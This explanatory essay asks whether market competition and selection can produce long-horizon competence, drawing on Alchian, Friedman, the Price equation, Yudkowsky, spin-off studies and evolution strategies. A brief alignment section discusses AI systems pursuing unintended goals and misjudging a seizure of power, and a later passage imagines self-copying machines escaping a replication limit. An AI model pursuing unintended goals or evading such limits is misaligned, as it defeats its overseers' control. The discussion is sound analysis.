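# Whether competition and selection can produce long-horizon competence

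## What it means for selection to act as feedback

Selection is a change in the make-up of a population because some members survive, grow or leave copies at a higher rate than others. The idea is most familiar from evolutionary biology, but economists have long applied it to firms, and other scholars to cultures and AI systems. Part of its appeal is that it seems to work without anyone understanding why. If badly run firms close and well-run firms expand, business practice can improve even if no manager could say which practices mattered.

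Feedback from selection would matter most for skills that are hard to learn from experience. Some decisions take decades to show results, some come up only once in a career, and some have outcomes so mixed with the effects of other causes that nobody can trace them back to the decision. Competition among many actors might supply the feedback that each actor lacks, but whether and when it does has long been disputed.

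### A manager with one bit of feedback

Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. Over many years, its managers choose a business model, rent premises, place advertisements, and hire people who make further decisions, for a total of millions or billions of choices. The outcome gives them one bit of information about all of those choices. If the firm failed, the cause may have been a bad accountant, too little research, a new regulation, a foreign crisis or the wrong city. A manager whose firm survived learns hardly more, since it may have survived despite half of what the manager did. Computer scientists call the task of working out which earlier decisions produced a later result the credit assignment problem.

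A learner can improve from a crude signal if it gets the signal often enough. The same essay quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on training a program to play the video game Pong from wins and losses alone. In each batch of 100 games, the program makes about 20,000 moves. If it wins 12 games, the training method makes all 2,400 moves in those games slightly more likely and all 17,600 moves in the lost games slightly less likely, including the good ones. The program learns almost nothing reliable from any one game. But over roughly 200,000 games, good moves appear in wins slightly more often than bad moves do, and the program ended up slightly better than the game's built-in opponent. The manager gets the same kind of signal, but only once.

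A population of firms, by contrast, provides many trials at once. Suppose 10,000 firms differ at random in most respects, half of them are cautious in lending to customers, and caution raises the chance of lasting ten years from 50% to 52%. About 2,600 cautious firms and 2,500 incautious ones will survive. That gap of 100 is about twice what luck alone would typically produce, and cautious firms now make up 51% of the total. No manager could have detected this effect by watching one firm. With only 100 firms, the expected gap would be one firm, which is too small to distinguish from luck.

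Selection can act as feedback in the sense that good decisions cluster among the survivors, so the population changes even if its members have learned nothing. The essay calls the method "horrifically expensive & slow" and adds that it works only under certain conditions, including sufficiently reliable copying.

### Selection, learning, imitation and design

Competence here means skill at choosing actions that bring about a wanted result. Long-horizon competence is that skill applied to decisions whose results arrive late, rarely, or mixed with the effects of many other causes. A baker finds out by evening whether the day's loaves sold, but may wait thirty years to find out whether the bakery could afford the pensions it promised. Research on human expertise, as the Backstop essay summarises it, finds that people become expert where they have repeated practice, quick feedback on objective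 outcomes, and a setting that stays the same, none of which the pension decision offers.

Fitness is a member's actual rate of survival, growth or copying, and it differs from competence. The two often go together, but a poorly run firm with government support may be very fit.

In *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, the economists Hodgson and Knudsen (2006) distinguish selection from learning by what changes. Selection changes a population's composition but not the properties of its members, whereas learning changes the properties of the same members. When a wolverine kills the slowest reindeer in a herd, the herd's average speed rises even though no reindeer runs faster than before. Their definition, which they take from the mathematician George Price, does not require the population to improve. It would also count as selection if the wolverine killed the fastest reindeer, or if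 a dictator shut down the most efficient firms.

They also separate two processes that everyday talk about "survival of the fittest" runs together. One round of removal among existing variants they call subset selection, and bankruptcy is their standard business example. The plainer word for it is sorting. Sorting can leave behind the best firms that already existed, but it cannot make a better one, and each round uses up some of the variety that it works on. What they call generative selection adds copying with small differences, so that new variants keep appearing. Repeated over many rounds this becomes cumulative selection, in which small improvements build on one another. ("Sorting" has a wider sense among biologists: Vrba and Gould, in *The hierarchical expansion of sorting and selection*, use it for any difference in birth and death rates, and keep "selection" for one cause of such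 differences.)

In a passage that Spiral Nature quotes, the biologist Richard Dawkins uses pebbles on a beach to illustrate the difference between single-step and cumulative selection. Waves sort the pebbles by size, which creates a little order without a designer, but the pebbles are "sorted once and for all" and no further order builds on the result. Complex abilities need cumulative selection because their parts have to fit together. Sterelny, in *Dawkins Vs. Gould*, gives the example of a horse born with a horn. The horn might look like a useful weapon, but it would harm the horse without a stronger skull and neck to carry the weight. Large random changes are nearly always disastrous, so adaptation proceeds by small steps, each of which has to survive selection. An elaborate long-horizon skill presumably also depends on parts that fit together, so it would need cumulative selection too.

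Imitation can be classed as learning or selection, depending on whether we track firms or their rules. A firm that copies a rival's pricing rule has learned, because it has changed its own behaviour, but the same event is selection among pricing rules, because one rule has gained a copy. The imitator needs to see that the rival succeeded but does not need to know why. Deliberate design requires much more, because somebody has to use a model of causes to work out in advance what will succeed.

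Real cases mix selection with learning and deliberate choice. Hodgson and Knudsen point out that managers deliberately choose the practices that later cause their firms to fail, so selection does not exclude intention. The Backstop essay describes an experiment in which DeepMind researchers intentionally combined learning and selection to train 30 programs to play capture-the-flag in a video game. Within matches, each program learned quickly from points for flags and attacks. These points were only loosely tied to victory, so a program could score many of them while its team lost. After each set of matches, a slower process therefore replaced weak programs with altered copies of better ones, judged by who had won. The essay interprets the market economy in the same way, with firms planning and learning by whatever internal measures they like and bankruptcy acting as a slow external check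 on those measures.

### Alchian's travellers

The classic argument that selection can substitute for understanding arose from a dispute among economists over whether firms maximise profits. *Wealth Dynamics in Competitive Markets* (Blume, 2011) lists papers by Hall and Hitch in 1939 and by Lester in 1946 that doubted they do. Armen Alchian conceded much of the doubters' case but argued that economic theory still held. According to the historian Clément Levallois in *One analogy can hide another* (2009), Alchian's interest in uncertainty grew out of military systems analysis at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

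Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, starts from the fact that an action taken under uncertainty has a range of possible outcomes, and that the ranges for different actions overlap. One action may offer a higher average profit with a wider spread, and another a lower average with a narrower one. Neither can be said to "maximise profit", so the instruction to do so cannot guide anyone. To survive in a market, a firm only has to make a profit, not the maximum profit. Firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses do not, whatever reasoning led to either result. Success is also relative to the competitors present, as in a race where the fastest runner wins even if every runner is loafing.

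To show how much selection can do without foresight, Alchian imagines thousands of travellers who set out from Chicago and pick their roads at random. Only one road has gasoline stations. An economist who knows which one can predict that all continuing traffic will soon be on it. No traveller chose that road for a reason, though observers might call those on it wise. If someone moves the gasoline to another road, stranded travellers there start up again and the pattern of traffic changes, although nobody has changed course. Alchian says the environment has "adopted" the survivors, rather than the survivors having adapted to it.

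He applies the same reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise and every businessman truthfully answers a questionnaire by saying that he does not adjust his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour relative to capital still have lower costs than the rest, and more of them survive. The average firm therefore ends up using less labour, as theory predicts.

In the same paper that founded the selection argument, Alchian raised a serious difficulty for inferring competence from survival, which is that firms can survive by luck. He borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair stops when the early leader loses the lead and the players are level again. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. If the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs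 would still be playing after a thousand years. We therefore can't infer that a firm is skilled from its having lasted a hundred years unless we know how many firms started out and what risks they took.

He reintroduces purposeful behavior only after this. Firms copy whatever successful firms appear to have in common, and he regards conventional mark-ups and accounting ratios as codified imitations of past success. Some firms innovate deliberately, while others imitate badly and happen to find something better. Imitation, innovation and positive profits are thus the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection.

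Alchian doubts that a single firm could reach the same result by trial and error. The firm would have to be able to tell whether each trial had succeeded, and every step on the way to the best position would have to be an improvement. A nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can climb to the top of one rock and never reach the top of the mound. In a changing environment, the firm can't even tell whether a trial succeeded, because it cannot compare today's result with what another action would have brought. "Trial and error becomes survival or death", he writes, and success is found through many scattered attempts across the economic system.

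### Friedman's stronger claim

Three years later, Milton Friedman used a similar idea to defend standard theory in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He argues that a theory should be judged by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. Leaves grow on a tree as if each leaf sought the most sunlight, and an expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the mathematics of angles. In the same way, Friedman argues, firms behave as if they calculated costs and revenues and chose the course with the highest expected return, even if habit or chance actually drives their behaviour. Firms whose behaviour happens to match the calculation prosper and expand, and the others lose resources unless outsiders support them. Friedman calls this process "natural selection" and says that it helps to validate the theory, though he puts more weight on the theory's record of prediction.

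Friedman cites Alchian's paper as close in spirit to his own example of the leaves, but he claims much more for selection than Alchian did. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a 2017 special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, contrasts Alchian's process, which yields firms that are better than their actual rivals, with Friedman's, which yields firms that behave optimally. The gap is wide for long-horizon competence, because under Alchian's argument the firms in an industry could all remain bad at planning thirty years ahead if none of them was good at it to begin with.

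Friedman's illustrations are also easy cases. A billiard player sees where the ball goes within seconds and has taken the shot thousands of times. A leaf that gets no sun stops growing. Neither example shows that selection can produce the right answer to a question that comes up once in a generation.

### Errors of capability and errors of value

Some AI researchers rely on a related idea, that failure tends to correct a system's false beliefs but not its unintended goals. A system with false beliefs about how steel bends will build bridges that fall down, whatever it wants them for, and the failures give it reason to revise those beliefs. A system with a goal its makers did not intend runs into no comparable failure and may pursue that goal very successfully.

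Soares develops this into a forecast in *A central AI alignment problem*. He argues that good capabilities form "something like an attractor well" because many different training tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, so systems converge on those lessons from many starting points. He argues that a system's goals can still vary, and that nothing pulls them towards human preferences with similar force. His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but the humans it produced invented condoms, which let them have sex without conceiving.

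Critics answer that the asymmetry depends on who supplies the feedback. Developers can penalise an AI's bad conduct as readily as its bad predictions, and animal breeders select for temperament as well as strength. *Sharp left turn discourse*, a review of the debate by the researcher Steven Byrnes, presents the optimists' view that an AI robustly motivated to obey can carry that motivation into many new situations. The pessimists doubt that the motivation is robust enough to last while the system keeps changing its own ideas and options.

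Both sides mostly assume that capability errors get corrected. That is reasonable for building bridges, but much less obviously true for long-horizon decisions. A false belief about how to hold an alliance together for fifty years, or about when an attempt to seize power would succeed, may never lead to a clear failure, and then it can persist as easily as an unintended goal. An AI could become superb at engineering and stay mediocre at long-horizon decisions.

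Soares could answer that humans reached the Moon without generations of selection against bad rocket engineers, because general reasoning carried over from other tasks. The crux is how much carries over to fields with almost no feedback, which is a question about learning and transfer. Selection is a separate route to the same competence, and it would work even if nothing carried over.

### The argument in five premises

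The general claim is that competition can make a population good at long-horizon decisions even if no member can learn to make them well from its own experience. It rests on five premises.

1. **Variants differ in competence.** Some firms, investors, cultures or AI systems already handle the decisions in question better than others, and the difference is stable enough to persist from one decision to the next.
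2. **Competence affects survival.** Those that decide better survive, grow or spread at a higher rate, by a margin large enough to show through luck and through everything else that affects their fate.
3. **Others copy the winners.** Successors resemble the successful closely enough to inherit what made them succeed, including parts that nobody has identified.
4. **There are enough rounds.** Removal and copying repeat often enough for small advantages to add up to a real skill.
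5. **The future resembles the past.** The traits that succeeded in earlier rounds still work in the conditions where the population next has to use them.

Alchian's example of the travellers meets only some of these premises. The first two hold in a simple form, because the travellers take different roads and only those on a road with gasoline can keep going. But no later traveller copies a survivor's route, and there is only one round, so the example is a case of sorting. The travellers on the right road also know nothing that would help them if the gasoline moved to another road.

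## What selection needs in order to build competence

Alchian's travellers lacked copying, and cumulative selection depends on how accurate the copying is. Evolutionary biologists have an exact way to state how much a population gains from selection and how much it loses in copying. The dispute over whether firms can evolve is largely about the losses in copying.

### The Price equation

George Price, whose definition of selection Hodgson and Knudsen adopt, also derived an equation for how the average of any trait changes from one round to the next. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it in this form (with the subscripts left out):

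Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

- **z** is a member's value for the trait. If the trait is a practice that a firm either has or lacks, z is 1 or 0, and the average z̄ is the share of the population that has it.
- **Δz̄** is the change in that average over one round.
- **w** is relative fitness, meaning a member's share of the population after the round, counting its successors, divided by its share before. Across the population w averages 1.
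- **Cov(w, z)** is the covariance of fitness and trait: the average of w times z, minus the product of their separate averages. It is positive when members with more of the trait grow faster.
- **Δz** is the difference between the trait value of a member's successors and the member's own.
- **E(w Δz)** is the average of that difference over all the original members, after multiplying each difference by the member's fitness.

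Each member contributes successors in proportion to w, so the new average is E(w(z + Δz)). Subtracting the old average, E(z), leaves E(wz) − E(z) + E(w Δz). Because w averages 1, E(wz) − E(z) is the covariance of w and z. Gardner calls this covariance the selection term and E(w Δz) the transmission term.

Suppose firms with a good practice make up half of an industry by size. These firms grow 5% in a year and the rest do not grow. The industry grows 2.5%, so w is 1.05/1.025, or about 1.024, for the good firms and about 0.976 for the others. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.024 − 0.5, or about 0.012. If copying is perfect, the transmission term is zero and the practice's share rises from 50% to about 51.2%.

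Suppose the good firms grow by opening branches, and only 80% of the new branches take up the practice. The transmission term is then about −0.005, and the share reaches only 50.7%. If only half of the new branches take it up, the whole gain is cancelled and the share stays at 50%. Established branches can also lose the practice. If 2% of the good firms' business loses it each year and nobody else adopts it, the share rises to 58% and levels off. At yearly losses above about 4.8%, the practice dies out, even though the firms that have it grow faster.

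The transmission term can also be positive. Hodgson and Knudsen point out that among firms it includes exploration and innovation, so an industry whose firms all learn will improve through this term even if none of them closes.

Gardner stresses that the equation is an identity and predicts nothing by itself. Critics have compared it to explaining that a football team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. The equation cannot show whether far-sighted firms grow faster, but it shows which two quantities a researcher would have to measure to find out. If w is the growth that actually occurred, the equation also counts luck as selection. To remove chance, Gardner replaces actual fitness with expected fitness, which is much harder to observe.

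### Yudkowsky's conditions

Many people infer that wherever actors compete for limited resources and pass on their traits, evolution must follow. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that this leaves out how strong the selection is. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, lists what it takes for selection to produce complex adaptations:

1. The entities replicate.
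2. They differ substantially in their traits.
3. They differ substantially in how much they reproduce.
4. The traits stay correlated with reproduction.
5. Copies preserve the traits accurately over many generations.
6. New members frequently make up a large part of the breeding population.
7. All of this holds through many rounds.

The third condition requires a trait to make a large enough difference to fitness, because the equation contains a covariance and not a correlation. Yudkowsky imagines a self-copying machine that makes a copy every 1,000 seconds, and a variant that needs 999.99999 seconds. The variant's trait predicts faster copying perfectly, but it would hardly spread because the difference in speed is so small. Similarly, a firm that plans its pensions very well may gain little from selection if good planning adds almost nothing to its growth. Fitness in the equation is also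 relative. A gene that saved its whole species from extinction would not become more common, since it would help carriers and non-carriers alike. In the same way, a bank whose caution prevents a general panic gains no advantage over the reckless banks it saves.

Yudkowsky's main case against corporate evolution rests on the fifth condition. Much of a corporation's character comes from its chief officers, and it cannot copy them when it founds a subsidiary. If a firm's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, the effects of selection can accumulate over about four generations at most, because earlier effects are lost. DNA, by contrast, is copied with about one error per hundred million bases per generation. That is accurate enough for a gene with a 3% advantage to spread over 768 generations and for a second gene that depends on it to arise afterwards. He adds that even if corporations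 copied themselves perfectly, they would have had at most ten generations so far.

He grants that incompetent firms go bankrupt, so the firms we see are more competent than a random sample. But he compares this to the night sky, where we are less likely to see stars that burned out soon after they formed. A star that burns longer does not pass the trait on, so nobody expects stars to contain intricate machinery that prolongs their lives. He concludes that human intelligence produces the complex features of corporations, which take hundreds of bits of information to specify, and that bankruptcy accounts for only "a handful of additional bits".

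Even a few bits of information from selection may be valuable. A round of bankruptcies that removes half of the candidates supplies about one bit, which is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities. Designing a pension scheme takes far more information than that, but actuaries can do the designing. They may be unable to learn from experience which of two finished schemes will still be solvent in forty years. Bankruptcy might pick out the better one, since that choice takes only one bit.

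### Why the best firms do not take over

Gwern Branwen reaches a similar conclusion in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, writing that evolution needs variation, selection and replication, and that corporations have only the first two. If they also replicated, he argues, the hyper-efficient descendants of a single corporation from fifty years ago would by now own every industry, and still more efficient offshoots would be replacing them. The best-run firms do not clone themselves, although Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues found in *Corporate performances and market selection* that large differences in efficiency between firms persist for years.

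A bacterium's offspring is almost identical to its parent, but Gwern writes that a division spun off from a large company may be nothing like the parent and may lack whatever made it succeed. An acquired company, meanwhile, tends to keep its own character. A firm also fails to copy itself over time, as its founders leave, its culture fades and it grows sluggish. Gwern contrasts firms with software such as the game-playing program AlphaZero, whose copies all perform as well as the original. He expects bankruptcy to hold corporate performance to a baseline, with "perhaps modest improvement over time".

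The absence of an ur-corporation is weaker evidence than it looks. Competition law, limits on how much one management can oversee, and differences between markets would all stop a single firm from taking over, even if it could copy itself perfectly. And if rivals quickly adopted a leading firm's methods, those methods could spread through the whole economy without the firm growing. Testing that possibility requires tracking practices instead of companies.

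### Routines as the thing inherited

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter made this shift in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They identified a firm's stable traits with its routines, its settled ways of setting prices, hiring staff or running a production line. Winter came to the subject through Friedman's claim that selection makes firms behave like profit maximisers. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) recalls exploring the claim in his doctoral thesis with simple models of an industry and finding that it depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. In *Evolutionary Theorizing in Economics*, Nelson and Winter (2002) describe routines as the product of both learning and selection.

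Hodgson and Knudsen compare routines to genes and firms to the organisms that carry them. For one routine to count as a copy of another, the original must help cause the copy, the copy must resemble the original, and the information behind the resemblance must come from the original. The method of copying does not matter. People can pick up the habit of using chopsticks from a teacher, from watching a diner or from a film. The closest business equivalent to biological copying is a headquarters that uses one template to open a long series of outlets. On this view, a routine can have a long line of descendants even if the firm that invented it has none. But Hodgson and Knudsen say little is known about which social units replicate this way.

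A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay objected that a successful idea is likely to spread between corporations without anything resembling reproduction. Another reader replied that W. Edwards Deming and others had spent decades urging American manufacturers to adopt statistical quality control, and that few had done so even by the late 1980s. The first reader then changed "likely" to "conceivably". This exchange is anecdotal, but it suggests that firms can be slow to copy even a practice whose benefits show up within months and whose advocates are eager to teach it. Good judgement about events thirty years away would be harder still to copy, because imitators cannot yet see who has it.

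Fast imitation also weakens selection. Once every rival has a practice, the firm that invented it no longer grows faster because of it. Steven Klepper's model of the American car industry, in *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital* (2001), assumes that all firms copy each innovation free of charge after one period, so it soon lowers everyone's costs equally. Rivals in the model cannot copy a firm's productivity at research, which keeps producing the next innovation, though employees who leave to found their own firms can carry some of that ability with them. These are assumptions of the model, not findings, but they show how a rival may be able to copy what a competent firm did last year without acquiring the competence that led to it.

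### What spin-offs inherit

Klepper then looked for inheritance in the records of two industries. In *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters*, Klepper (2009) traced the origins of 714 firms that entered American car making by 1925. He classed 142 as spin-offs, meaning at least one founder had worked for another car maker. Departing employees create these spin-offs, whereas the parent firm creates the divisions that Gwern discusses.

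Firms that made leading cars had more spin-offs than other firms, and their spin-offs did better. About 27% of the Detroit spin-offs with a leading parent started in the top three size classes, compared with about 4% of spin-offs elsewhere. Among spin-offs of leading firms, the nine that started largest had an 87% lower yearly risk of leaving the industry, other things equal, and the next 24 had a 43% lower risk. Among makers of integrated circuits, spin-offs from the top twenty producers had an 84% lower risk. That figure may overstate their advantage, since Klepper could fully trace parentage only for firms large enough to appear on a list of industry sales. He also cites related work which found that chip spin-offs tended to make the same types of chip as their parents. *Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance* (Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues, 2004) found that in disk drives, the more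 capable a parent was when its employees left, the more capable the new firm was.

So the claim that firms have no heredity is too strong, but it is less clear what the new firms inherited. Leading companies may have hired abler people, who would have founded good firms wherever they had worked, or investors may have trusted a famous former employer. *Scaling Production*, a later re-examination of the Detroit case, points out that Klepper's argument relies mainly on how long firms survived. Departing employees also pass on their former employer's practices imperfectly. A summary by the Strategic Management Society, *SMJ study highlights how new establishments of parent firms outperform spinouts*, describes research with census data from 30 American states in which parent firms' own new establishments did better than firms founded by former employees. That would fit more accurate copying inside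 the firm, although parents also have more money and can keep the best ideas.

Cumulative selection requires copying with changes, and spin-offs do change what they copy from their parent firms. Klepper (2007), in *Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit as the Capital*, attributes spin-offs to disputes inside the parent firm, which employees settle by leaving to do things their own way. These changes are deliberate, so they may be better than random mutations, at least where the founders have had enough feedback to know what was wrong.

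Two of Yudkowsky's other conditions hold less well. Competent firms did not reliably have more offspring. Texas Instruments was as innovative as Fairchild Semiconductor and consistently had a larger market share, but it had far fewer spin-offs. Most of Silicon Valley's chip makers descend from Fairchild, which was based in California. Klepper wonders whether Fairchild's culture or California's refusal to enforce non-compete agreements explains the difference. In disk drives, Agarwal and colleagues found that firms strong in both technology and pioneering new markets produced fewer spin-offs than firms strong in only one.

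These industries also went through few generations of firms. By 1975 four of Fairchild's descendants were among the top ten chip producers, three of them direct spin-offs and the fourth a second-generation descendant. In cars, 82 firms entered in 1907, but only 15 entered between 1923 and 1966. After roughly 25 years new firms had almost stopped appearing, while old ones kept closing. This kind of heredity could concentrate an industry's existing skill in a few lineages, but two or three generations leave little room for a new, complex skill to evolve.

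### What a single round can do

The number of American car makers fell from 272 in 1909 to 9 in 1941. Losing that many firms transforms an industry even if nothing new evolves, and Hodgson and Knudsen note that sorting can change a population of firms within days. Another comment under Yudkowsky's essay makes the same point using Yudkowsky's example of self-copying machines. Suppose that every machine contains a circuit that stops it from copying itself without limit, and that an error disables the circuit in one of them. Its descendants would soon vastly outnumber all the others. This could be a catastrophe, even though it takes only one step of selection and no new complexity.

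A single round of selection can also favour competence, provided that some members already have it. Suppose 100 of 10,000 firms are prepared for a rare financial crisis. If the crisis destroys 10% of the prepared firms and 99% of the others, 90 prepared and 99 unprepared firms remain, and the prepared share rises from 1% to 48%. Ordinary growth at a few per cent a year would take far longer to produce such a change. A second such crisis would destroy nearly all the remaining unprepared firms, but the survivors would be no better prepared than before.

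## How fast selection works and how much it can teach

Crises that raise prepared firms from 1% to 48% of an industry at once are rare. Usually, better firms only grow slightly faster than their rivals or close slightly less often. Simple arithmetic shows how long such small differences take to change an industry.

### How long a better variant takes to overtake

Suppose the firms that use a better practice start with total business A₀ and grow at a steady rate a. The other firms start with B₀ and grow at a rate b. After t years, the others are larger by a factor of (B₀/A₀) × e^(−(a − b)t). The better practice draws level when this factor falls to 1, which happens at

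t = ln(B₀/A₀) / (a − b)

The overtaking time is therefore the logarithm of the initial disadvantage divided by the growth advantage, which is the difference in growth rate per period. A practice with 1% of the business has rivals with a combined size 99 times its own, and ln 99 is about 4.6. It needs about 460 years to reach 50% if its growth advantage is 1% a year, and about 46 years if the advantage is 10%.

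How long a practice takes to spread depends much less on its starting share than on its growth advantage. A practice that starts at one part in 10,000 takes only twice as long as one that starts at one part in 100, but cutting the advantage to a hundredth makes it take a hundred times as long. The cautious lenders described earlier had a 52% chance of lasting ten years, against 50% for other firms. That is an advantage of about 0.4% a year, so caution would take nearly 1,200 years to spread from 1% to half of all firms. Selection among investors is also very slow in Hongjun Yan's calibration of financial markets.

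The formula assumes perfect copying and a constant advantage, and it ignores luck. Imperfect copying lengthens the time, and bad luck can wipe out a good practice while only one or two firms have it. The formula gives the time in periods, which can be shorter than a year. Programs that compete and copy themselves daily, with a 10% advantage per day, would complete the same change in 46 days.

### How much one round can teach

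Each round of selection also supplies a limited amount of information. Removing half of the candidates gives about one bit. Yudkowsky's essay *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of two parents with 16 children, only two of whom survive to reproduce. Going from 16 to two takes three halvings, which gives three bits. In general, removing a fraction d of a population supplies at most log₂(1/(1 − d)) bits.

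For firms this comes to very little per year. The UK's Office for National Statistics reports that 9.8% of businesses closed in 2024, which gives at most 0.15 bits. Euronews (2025), citing Eurostat, reports a rate of 8.5% for the European Union in 2023, or 0.13 bits. At these rates an industry needs seven or eight years to gain one bit, even if every closure is informative. Eurostat's *Business demography statistics* shows wide variation between countries, with provisional rates for 2022 that range from 3.1% in Greece (0.05 bits) to 25.1% in Estonia (0.42 bits).

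Young firms face much harsher selection. Only 38.4% of the British businesses born in 2019 were still active five years later, so closures could have provided up to 1.4 bits of information about that group. But few results of a firm's long-term decisions appear in its first five years, so most of this information must be about other things.

Actual selection also falls far short of the limit, because many closures have nothing to do with the skill. The British figures count any business that stops trading, for whatever reason. In the example of the cautious lenders, 4,900 of 10,000 firms closed within ten years, which could have supplied up to 0.97 bits. But nearly all the closures reflected luck or other traits, so the share of cautious firms moved only from 50% to 51%, which carries about 0.0003 bits.

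The limit caps how far one round can shift a population's make-up, but not what the population can accumulate over many rounds. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) prove a looser bound on accumulation. It depends on a measure of how unequal fitness is within a population, which they call the cost of selection. In the simple case where a fraction d dies and the survivors reproduce equally, this cost is at most log₂(1/(1 − d)), the same quantity as above. The information gained per generation can be as high as this cost multiplied by the number of members.

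Population size matters because Hledík and colleagues measure information against what chance alone would have produced. In a finite population without selection, one variant eventually takes over by luck. Weak selection only has to shift the odds of which one it is, and chance completes the takeover without adding to the cost of selection. Strong selection is far less efficient. Forcing a variant held by one member to take over in a single generation yields only one bit per unit of cost. Earlier researchers had derived stricter limits from models that left chance out. In one simulation by Hledík and colleagues, a population of 40 members, each with 1,000 sites that could mutate, maintained 88 bits at a cost of about 0.001 bits per generation.

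This may explain why a simulation failed to match Yudkowsky's calculation of how much useful information a genome could hold, a mismatch he noted in a warning added to his essay. The programmer Wei Dai rewrote the simulation and found that the amount of information a genome could support rose with the inverse square of the mutation rate. The formula of Hledík and colleagues for weak selection has the same form when mutations are common relative to population size.

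Firms are unlikely to benefit much from the looser bound. The simulated population copied itself accurately for thousands of generations, whereas the lineages of car makers and chip makers lasted only a few. The trait under selection was also a count of favourable sites, each of which helped regardless of the others. A skill whose parts have to fit together is harder to build through weak selection on each part separately.

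### How luck hides skill

Anyone who wants to copy a good strategy has to recognise it first. Suppose a firm grows 2% a year faster than its rivals on average, but luck moves the yearly difference up or down with a standard deviation of 6%. Over T years, luck leaves an error of about 6%/√T in the firm's average lead. A common rule of thumb accepts a difference as real once it is twice this standard error:

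2% = 2 × 6%/√T, so √T = 6 and T = 36 years

An edge half as large would need four times as long, or 144 years. If luck follows a bell curve, the better firm with the original edge has a 37% chance of being behind after one year and a 15% chance after ten. A manager could run the better strategy for a whole career and still have little evidence that it was better.

An observer can detect the edge sooner by averaging the results of several firms that use the same strategy. If n firms have independent luck, this takes 36/n years, or three years with 12 firms and one year with 36. Shared luck limits the gain, because an event that hits every firm at once counts more like one trial than like many. If the correlation between any two firms' luck is ρ, the time becomes 36 × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) years. With a correlation of 0.25, no number of firms could bring it below nine years.

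The better strategy's share tends to grow at the same rate whether or not anyone has noticed its edge, but with an edge of 2% a year it would still take about 230 years to go from 1% to 50%. Pooling is useful because it lets other firms identify the strategy and copy it, which can be much faster than waiting for its users to outgrow everyone else. The calculation assumes that ordinary years are representative, but a strategy with rare, very large losses could look excellent for all 36 years.

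### Learning from final scores alone

Computer scientists can run many more trials than an economy can, and some of their methods use only final results. Evolution strategies are a family of such methods that dates from the 1960s and 1970s. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used one to train neural networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Each round has four steps:

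1. Start with one network, whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called parameters.
2. Make many copies and add a different small random change to the parameters of each.
3. Run every copy through a whole game and record only its total score.
4. Average the random changes, weighting each by its copy's score, and shift the original network a short way in that direction.

The new parameters are θ + (α/nσ) Σ Fᵢεᵢ, where θ stands for the old parameters, n is the number of copies, εᵢ is the random change to copy i, Fᵢ is that copy's score, σ sets the size of the changes, and α sets the size of the step. On average, the sum is proportional to the covariance between score and change, so each step is a version of the selection term in Price's equation, although the method blends all the copies instead of keeping the survivors.

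Evolution strategies do not use the timing of rewards within a game. Standard reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, usually varies individual actions, as Karpathy's Pong program did. Each action then adds randomness, and Salimans and colleagues show that the variance, or noise, in the learning signal grows nearly in proportion to the number of actions. Evolution strategies add randomness only once per copy, so the noise does not grow with the length of the game. Engineers can reduce the noise in the standard method by giving less weight to later rewards, but this biases learning when actions have lasting effects.

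On most Atari games, evolution strategies needed 3 to 10 times as much data to match a standard method. Methods that model causes can need far less. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* cites PILCO, a program that learns a model of its surroundings and plans with it. PILCO can learn to balance a pole on a cart in about 10 attempts, while standard methods can struggle to do so within 10,000. But PILCO needs so much computation that it cannot handle problems much harder than that. Evolution strategies are easy to spread over many computers because each computer only has to report a score. Using 1,440 parallel processes, Salimans and colleagues took under ten minutes to train a simulated humanoid to walk.

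Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used evolution strategies to train large language models, which have billions of parameters, with only 30 copies per round. Researchers had long doubted that the approach could work on models that large. Earlier projects had used 10,000 or more copies per round for networks with a few million parameters at most. The team trained the models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and scored only complete answers. The accuracy of one model with three billion parameters rose from 10% to 60.5%, while the best result from reinforcement learning was 32.5%.

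Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, found that partway through training, all 30 altered copies usually scored worse than the original, yet the original kept improving. Almost any random change of that size damages a well-tuned model, but changes that point partly in a useful direction do less damage. Averaging the 30 changes preserves the useful part and shrinks the irrelevant part by a factor of √30, or about 5.5. When Dailey and colleagues instead took a small step towards the best copy alone, the model improved less.

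Bankruptcy is closer to that weaker method, because it keeps the firms that did best and loses most of what could be learned from the others. An industry could pool more of this information by studying its failed firms, but someone would have to record what those firms had done differently.

Evolution strategies beat reinforcement learning only in some settings. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on mathematical problems with equal computing budgets. Reinforcement learning brought larger gains when a model had one attempt per problem, but evolution strategies did better when it had 16 or 32 attempts and needed only one correct answer. After training on school mathematics, models trained with reinforcement learning did worse than the untrained models at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons. This is probably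 because reinforcement learning concentrates on solutions that already work and loses the variety that further selection would need.

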